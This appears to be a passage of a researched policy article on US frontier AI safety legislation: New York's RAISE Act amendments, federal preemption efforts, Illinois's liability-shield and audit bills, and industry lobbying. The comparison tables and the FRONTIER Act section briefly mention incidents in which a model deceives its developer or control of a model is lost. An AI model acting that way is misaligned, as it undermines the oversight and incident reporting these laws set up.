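On June 17, after the vote, NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) complained that developers "cannot possibly foresee every potential misuse of their models". Print B did not require them to. NetChoice quoted the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" as if it created a duty to predict misuse, but in the bill it limited what a developer was responsible for. The complaint about "unreasonable risk" was fairer, since the ban on releases depended on that phrase and the bill did not define it. Courts apply similar standards in many areas of law, but a company deciding whether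 to release a model would have had little guidance at first.

NetChoice also argued that requiring developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. It cited its own lawsuit against a California law that made businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. Although the argument targets one provision, it would apply to almost any law that makes developers publish a safety framework, including SB 53. An amendment that fully addressed it would have removed the core of the RAISE Act.

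CCIA (2025), which called for a veto on the same day, appears to have described an earlier version of the bill. It said the bill would "eliminate the legal protections" that developers use to manage the risk of misuse, which fits print A's clause on contracts, but that clause was no longer in the bill. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, wrote the next day that the RAISE Act and other bills would impose heavy compliance burdens, especially on startups, but it named no provision.

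### How the sponsors answered

Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December, before introducing the bill. He said some responded with "very substantive engagement", while others, particularly California venture capital groups, declined to exchange "real red lines" (marked-up text) and later spent heavily to stop the bill. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies that had lost the argument and used money instead. Wiener had made the same complaint about Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in 2024.

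Print B narrowed several clauses that critics had attacked, but the sponsors argued against more general criticism. When critics warned of a patchwork of state laws, Bores replied that a federal law would be best, but "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes said Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag". He dismissed broader warnings about innovation by comparing the bill to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini", City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported.

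### How a governor renegotiates a passed bill

New York's governor, like California's, formally chooses between signing a bill and vetoing it, but in practice can also negotiate changes. The legislature usually finishes in June, and the governor's decision can wait until the end of the year, as MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* explained. Meanwhile, the governor's staff can send back a marked-up bill. If legislative leaders accept the changes, the governor signs the original, and the legislature passes a second bill in the new year to amend it. New Yorkers call this a chapter amendment, because each new law becomes a chapter of that year's laws.

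The RAISE Act itself did not oblige the legislature to keep its promise to Hochul, but breaking that promise would have made her unlikely to accept another. She had the stronger position before signing. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told City & State that a veto looked likely if her proposal was final.

Changing a bill after the legislature has voted can save it from a governor's veto. It also moves the most important drafting out of public view, after the hearings have ended. The public knew about Hochul's first proposal only through leaks.

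The amendment Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, delayed the law's start to January 1, 2027. The original law was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so the version passed in June, including its ban on dangerous releases, appears to have been in force for eight days in March.

### What changed

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports, citing sources who had seen Hochul's December draft, that it replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with nearly verbatim text from SB 53. The table compares that proposal with the two printed versions of the bill and the final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

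| Subject | Print A, spring 2025 | Print B, passed in June | Hochul's December proposal | Final law, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | Same | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
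| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Incidents that hurt nobody | Reportable if they show a greater risk of critical harm | Same | Mostly not reportable | Reportable only if a model deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
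| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also got larger fines for repeat violations and stronger wording on frameworks. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks, while California requires it to describe how it approaches them. The difference in wording may matter little, since the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical.

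The new office is probably the most valuable gain, because it can write regulations and require further reports, which lets New York tighten some duties without another vote of the legislature. Large developers must file a statement of ownership with the office every two years and pay for its work. The law bars them from operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, though the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

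The faster deadline matters less because the final law took its definition of an incident from California. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell outside that definition, though Print B, like SB 1047, might have covered it. A company therefore probably would not have had to report such an event under New York's final law, despite the 72-hour deadline. The new office could close that gap by regulation.

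Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", which was arguably true of its deadlines and oversight. But its whistleblower protections are weaker than California's, because the section dropped after print A was never restored.

The switch from computing costs to revenue excluded companies that had spent heavily on training but sold little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Hochul's draft also dropped a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The clause was meant to cover Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quotes a critic of the draft who said "they just let China off the hook". That overstates the loss, because even under print B, a company that distilled models had no duties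 unless it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

### Who asked for California's text

The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent the most visibly against the bill in 2025. State records reviewed by Transformer show that the network had lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, including one to recruit people to "champion responsible AI". It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements about the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook advertisements offered viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their lobbying money on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

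Opponents first asked for a veto. After Newsom signed SB 53, they could also ask for a law like California's. Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, told City & State that if New York adopted a similar framework, "we've just created a national standard".

An amendment could satisfy this version of the patchwork argument, which made it far more useful to a governor than a demand to wait for Congress. Samuels did not mention that copying SB 53 would add little except a second attorney general who could enforce the rules, since the largest developers already had to obey them, or that it would discourage other states from going further. Dayen observed in The American Prospect that Hochul's rewrite might make federal preemption unnecessary, since the industry would get uniform rules from the states.

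Supporters of the June text also lobbied. In the Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), a group of parents described the bill as "minimalist guardrails" for only the very largest companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law after the deal. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". These statements are concessions in the sense used here, because both companies endorsed a law that requires safety frameworks and incident reports. But the companies made them when the release ban was already being dropped and opposition could no longer change the text, so they do not show that either company would have accepted print B.

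### The campaign against Bores

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 elections. In November 2025 it made Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, its first target. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the PAC also gave money to Hochul's reelection campaign. Bores also held a fundraiser that brought Hochul $250,000.

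The super PAC's first attack advertisement appeared the same week as Hochul's rewrite. It accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", Lapowsky reported. The group's leaders had called the bill "uninformed" and "bureaucratic" and said such laws would help China win the AI race. None of these criticisms mentioned the release ban, the 72-hour deadline or the fines. Other advertisements left out AI policy and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with federal immigration contracts.

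A short political advertisement has little room to discuss how to define a safety incident, and the same group could have made detailed arguments elsewhere. But the campaign continued for six months after the sponsors had agreed to a text close to California's, which removed most of the patchwork in question. By then the spending could not change the RAISE Act, but it could keep Bores out of Congress, where he might have worked on a federal law, and show other legislators that they might face similar campaigns if they sponsored such a bill.

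The main AI group on the other side was Public First Action, which favors regulation and had received $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI had both welcomed the signed law, but Anthropic and OpenAI's president were now funding opposite sides of the same race. The Greek news site hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* (2026) put the cost of this proxy war at $27 million.

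Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly (Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026). The result is weak evidence about what voters thought of AI regulation, or about how much the advertisements mattered, because the field was crowded (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026) and voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates. Other legislators may still draw the lesson the super PAC intended, whether or not its money decided the race.

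### How far the industry caused the changes

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated the changes by arguing that state laws should be uniform. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Bores also blamed pressure from large technology companies. The order of events is consistent with these accounts, since Tech:NYC asked for California's framework and Hochul then proposed it.

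Sources told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, so Hochul's first draft went beyond what the group wanted. One of these sources guessed that the super PAC had "scared her". Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. Neither statement establishes whether the super PAC influenced Hochul.

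Hochul explained her changes in her signing memorandum by saying the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This reason resembles NetChoice's complaint about vague standards, and it can explain why she removed the ban on "unreasonable risk". It cannot explain the lower fines or the revenue threshold, because the original figures were specific. A wish to match California explains all three changes.

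Industry influence is clearest in the provisions that Hochul's draft copied from California's SB 53: the narrower definition of an incident, the $500 million threshold and the $1 million fine. These provisions came from changes that weakened SB 53 over the summer of 2025, partly in response to CalChamber. They then became the starting point for negotiations in New York, where the legislature had already passed a stricter bill.

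In May 2026, Gounardes tried to recover part of what he had lost by introducing a bill that would make the new office set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", as LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) summarizes it. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee.

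## Federal preemption: the argument that only Congress should legislate

In 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that frontier models were a federal matter and that his state should hold back. From the spring of 2025, much of the industry asked Congress to stop all states from legislating. Congress can do this through federal preemption, under which a valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it or that it expressly displaces. Several attempts followed, in bills and in presidential orders. They differ most in whether they would replace the state safety duties they removed with federal ones.

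### The case for one federal rule

A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. Training a separate version for each state would be impractical, so a state law about training or testing affects the product in all fifty states. The strictest state in effect sets the rule for the others, including those whose legislators rejected it. States can also choose different definitions, forms and audit standards, and their laws could in principle conflict, for example if one state required a developer to publish test details that another required it to keep secret.

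The industry often supports this argument by counting bills. CCIA's *State Legislation* notes that nearly every state introduced an AI bill in 2025. That figure exaggerates the burden on frontier developers, since most bills fail and many concern other subjects, such as deepfakes.

Bullock (2026), who opposes broad preemption, makes a better argument in *Congress Should Do Something* that only the federal government has the staff, legal powers and experience to run a complicated safety regime. His main example is the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. The law calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to write rules about them. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who can win business by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of lax ones. Bullock also points out that xAI complied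 with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to make the company improve it. He expects the federal government to end up handling any serious national security risk from AI, and he wants it to start building expertise now because that takes years.

This argument is more persuasive than the one in OpenAI's 2024 letter because it identifies what a federal agency could do that a state could not. But it only supports passing a federal law, which Congress could do without overriding state laws. For example, the Commerce Department could license auditors while California continued to collect incident reports. To justify preemption, its supporters also have to show that having both federal and state rules does real harm.

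### Do the state laws conflict?

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, says the main duties in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough for a developer to run a single compliance program. All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds. The Illinois audit requirement adds a cost, but meeting it does not violate California law.

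Incident reporting is the duty on which the three laws differ most visibly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Reasonably believes one has happened | Reasonably believes one has happened |

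These deadlines do not conflict. Each sets only the latest time for a report, so a developer that tells all three states within 72 hours, or within 24 in an emergency, obeys all three laws. Crowell & Moring recommends planning around the shortest deadline. The developer must duplicate some paperwork and perhaps answer three sets of questions about one event, but any company able to train a frontier model can manage that.

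Audits could become a more serious problem, because repeating one to a different standard takes months of specialist work. In 2026, Massachusetts senators proposed outside evaluations every four months, and OpenAI warned them in a letter about "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Defenders of state laws also point out that Congress has not passed a substitute. California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws within ten months of one another. Bullock notes that House members drafting a federal version in 2026 copied parts of it almost word for word from SB 53. The Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", since the state laws increasingly work as a national standard.

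That answers the complaint about conflicting rules, but not the complaint that a few states are deciding for everyone. Voters in Ohio have no say in a national standard that California writes. The state laws may also diverge. New York's resembles California's largely because Governor Hochul insisted on it, and another governor might not.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would therefore have blocked rules on hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier safety. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws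 that treated AI like any other technology. The ban placed no safety duties on developers, and Bullock writes that it would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing".

Putting the ban in a budget bill meant the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, but every provision in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue. After the House passed the bill by a single vote, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

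OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged senators to adopt the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz publicly supported the ban.

Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times that ten years was far too long because AI was changing so fast. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he wanted a federal law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He would let states pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, which the federal standard could then override. Amodei accepted preemption in principle, but only once Congress had imposed its own requirements on developers.

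The opposition that mattered most came from state officials, many of them Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. Republicans controlled the Senate and needed no Democratic votes for the budget bill, so complaints from Democrats alone would probably have changed little. The governors and attorneys general were also defending laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as protections for children and consumers. The ban's breadth appealed to the industry, but it also drew more opponents than a ban on only frontier safety laws would have.

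Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz that exempted some such laws. She withdrew her support a day later and proposed deleting the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The ban had more support than that margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

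### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts proposals that might fail by themselves. Trump endorsed the idea the next day (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). A coalition of technology companies lobbied for it with the support of the White House's AI chief. But on December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that leaders were still looking for another bill (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

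Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, and directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. California stood to lose the most because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

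The order could not repeal any of those laws. Only Congress, or an agency authorized by Congress, can preempt a state statute, and Crowell & Moring doubted that the FCC had that power over AI. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One obvious theory, that the law burdens interstate commerce, became harder to argue in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork rules even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The threat to withhold money is also open to challenge, because Congress controls federal spending and the president cannot freely add conditions to it.

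An order can still change what states do even if the administration hasn't won in court. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes how the administration directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but the legislature had already postponed the law once under pressure from businesses. The Colorado cases therefore left open whether a law like SB 53 would survive a similar challenge.

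In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt statutes like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's theory as something to watch.

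### The federal bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework of recommendations for Congress. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) lists its six themes: children, energy, intellectual property, censorship, workforce training, and light regulation without a new agency. Catastrophic risk was not among them. The White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws, and the framework would have shielded developers from lawsuits. Technology companies praised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

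The debate changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said this led her to work with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium. On June 4 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act.

#### The June draft

The draft contained most of the duties in the state laws, including safety frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. It also required the largest developers to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. In exchange, it blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft still let states regulate how companies offered and used AI after release.

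Commentators disagreed about how much the ban covered. Some thought it would remove only the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thought judges would look at a law's effect as well as its wording, as they have with similar language in other statutes. On that reading, the draft would also have blocked a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps chatbot laws that a company could obey only by retraining its model. He was more worried that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative" because of its preemption clause.

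A group of just over 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the two parties, asked Congress on June 16 to remove that clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Civil rights groups objected that the draft did nothing about discrimination, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Tech Oversight had warned in an earlier letter to Trahan (2026) that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography. That fear was reasonable in May, before the text was public, but the draft's exception for the use of AI would probably have protected the law.

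The White House was also skeptical of strict duties on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. This gave developers a new reason to want a federal statute, because without one, officials could stop a release under laws written for other purposes and give the company no hearing.

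#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It shortened the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also counted any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it might have covered the Hugging Face break-in that fell outside California's law. State attorneys general who opted in could receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

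The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only with written reasons, time limits and a right to go to court. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this is the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Developers would accept a power that no state had claimed and gain protection from improvised orders like the one against Fable 5.

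Its preemption clause prohibited states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas where the bill itself imposed duties: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, although the word "new" could mean that existing laws would survive. The state duties could also end before the federal ones began, unless preemption waited for the federal deadlines. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to open its system for incident reports.

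Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the FRONTIER Act an improvement on the June draft but still wanted "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Democrats won the House in November, and on November 19 Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. States could still respond to new risks, but this would do little for a company that wants a single set of rules. Judges or officials would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which can be difficult. The June draft, for example, covered some incidents that harmed nobody and that New York's law leaves out, but it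 had a longer deadline and did not cover models that deceive their developers.

### Which proposals replaced the duties they removed?

A company that objects only to states imposing safety duties should want federal law to keep those duties. The proposals since 2025 show whether federal law would have kept them.

| Proposal | State laws it would block or challenge | Federal duties on catastrophic risk | Effect on state safety duties |
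|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for up to ten years | None | Removes them |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Those the administration considers onerous | None, though the FCC may consider a reporting standard | Tries to remove them |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those it considers unduly burdensome | None | Removes them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Replaces them, but also blocks other laws |
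| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same three subjects, plus emergency orders | Replaces them |

Congress might add duties later, as supporters of the first three could reply, but the industry would have much less reason to negotiate once the state laws were gone. The state laws gave Obernolte something to bargain over in 2026. He had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption, and found one only after agreeing to federal duties.

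### What the companies supported

Google, Meta and Microsoft do worst on this test. Their lobbyists supported a moratorium that contained no federal safety duties, and their safety promises of 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. But Microsoft also called for federal licensing of the most powerful models in 2023. Its support for the moratorium two years later is hard to reconcile with that, unless it was willing to give up state regulation first and wait for federal regulation. The lobbyists may also have been following a shared industry position that none of the three companies would have written by itself.

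OpenAI's position changed. It endorsed three federal bills in 2024 but described no safety duties in them, and in March 2025 it offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption. On June 2, 2026, it published a plan for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the plan's first proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the rules in recent and pending state laws. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, which Crowell & Moring quote it as calling "one of the strongest" of its kind. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a genuine forum objection because it named duties and asked Congress to impose them. The change came when three states had acted or were about to, and federal duties would add little to OpenAI's existing obligations.

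Anthropic has the most consistent record. It opposed the moratorium, supported state laws and proposed federal duties at each stage. In June 2026 it asked for more than any state required, including a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should not preempt state law without a "rigorous federal regime", and that even then Congress should displace only the functions it had chosen to take over. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development.

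But a federal law could meet Anthropic's condition for preemption and still be weaker in some ways than the state laws it replaced. The condition is that the law match the measures in Anthropic's own proposal, which gave companies 15 days to report an incident and counted a loss of control as an incident only if it caused death or injury. Such a law could replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois with a 15-day one, and would not require a company to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

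## Illinois and Massachusetts: liability limits and outside audits

While Congress argued over whether to override state laws, legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts took up liability for AI catastrophes and outside checks on developers' safety work, both of which California and New York had mostly left alone. OpenAI took a position on three of their proposals in 2026. In April it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over mass deaths, and in May it endorsed a stricter one that required yearly audits. In August it asked Massachusetts not to go further than Illinois.

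### The liability shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026. He had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer met three conditions. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety framework and followed it before releasing the model. It must also have published a report at the time of release that summarized its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks it found.

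SB 3444 defined a critical harm in nearly the same way as the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed in 2025: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model's crime-like conduct without meaningful human intervention. New York's legislature had used the definition to ban dangerous releases, but SB 3444 used it to list the disasters for which a careless developer would not be liable.

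The conditions were easy to meet. The framework needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, such as testing, risk thresholds and security, and the developer could redact trade secrets. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by complying with another state's similar law or, if it had a similar framework of its own, by agreeing to the European Union's code or letting a federal agency test its models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept the same EU and federal options in 2025. California required the largest developers to publish frameworks and reports, so they would have gained the shield mostly for work they were already doing.

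SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything, but a developer that published nothing did not get the liability shield. The bill defined only one violation, making a false or misleading statement in a certificate about a federal testing agreement, and set no penalty for it.

### Who could sue after a catastrophe

Suppose an extremist group uses a frontier model to help make a nerve agent and releases it in a Chicago train station, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 90. The model's developer had published and followed a safety framework, but its tests missed a simple way around the safeguards that a careful tester would have found.

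Without SB 3444, the survivors and the families of the dead could sue the developer for negligence. They might well lose, because they would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the attack, and the developer would blame the attackers. Under SB 3444, their claim would fail unless they proved that the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Acting recklessly roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. They could still sue the attackers, who probably could not pay. The clause might also have stopped the state from recovering the cost of its emergency response, because it was not limited to private lawsuits.

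If the same attack killed 20 people and seriously injured 60, with less than $1 billion in damage, it would not be a critical harm, because there would be only 80 victims. The shield would not apply, and the injured and the families of the dead could sue for negligence. The bill would therefore have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters but not for smaller ones.

Two law professors criticized this approach in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, their liability typically does not depend on their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

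One argument for a conditional shield is that it gives developers a reason to publish safety frameworks without the state forcing them to. Another is that no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe anyway. But the first argument mostly stopped applying once California made publication compulsory. The shield might also have discouraged developers from looking hard for problems their own frameworks didn't require them to test for, because a careless release becomes reckless if the developer knows about the risk.

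### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) presented the company's support as part of a wider effort by states to set policy without federal rules. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction by passing "aligned frameworks".

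Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, because developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters, but it was close to accurate for the disasters that frontier safety laws exist to prevent. Anthropic had taken a consistent position in California in 2024, when it wanted the state to rely on the threat of liability for much of what it did not trust a state agency to do.

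OpenAI retreated in May, when Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach and a path toward national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

Silence is usually poor evidence of what a company accepts, as the dispute over OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 showed. But Kwon had said nothing about the details of a bill he opposed, while the silence Niedermeyer described concerned the liability shield, the main provision of a bill OpenAI supported. SB 3444 included the framework and the report only as conditions for the shield, so the bill would have done almost nothing without it. OpenAI may have cared most about the clauses on European and federal standards,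 which fit its earlier requests, but those clauses also only offered other ways to qualify for the shield.

SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### The yearly audit in SB 315

In the same testimony, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Anthropic also supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of the act follows the California and New York laws, but it adds a yearly third-party audit of large developers.

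The auditor must examine whether the developer has published a framework covering the topics the law lists, complied with that framework, issued its transparency reports and avoided false statements about risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's obligations under the act. The act's audit requirement is somewhat narrower, covering only the section on frameworks and disclosures, so an auditor need not check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

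The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published in redacted form. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's signed report must describe and explain any material deviations from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

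Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. These rules would stop a developer from hiring a company it partly owns or paying a bonus for a clean report. They would not remove the incentive Bullock described for auditors to be undemanding. The law also does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor.

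A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The same limits apply if the developer breaks its own framework, so a critical audit report could give the Attorney General the evidence for a case. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, but it preserves people's rights under other laws, so the victims in the train station example could still sue for negligence.

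The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

### Could an auditor do the job?

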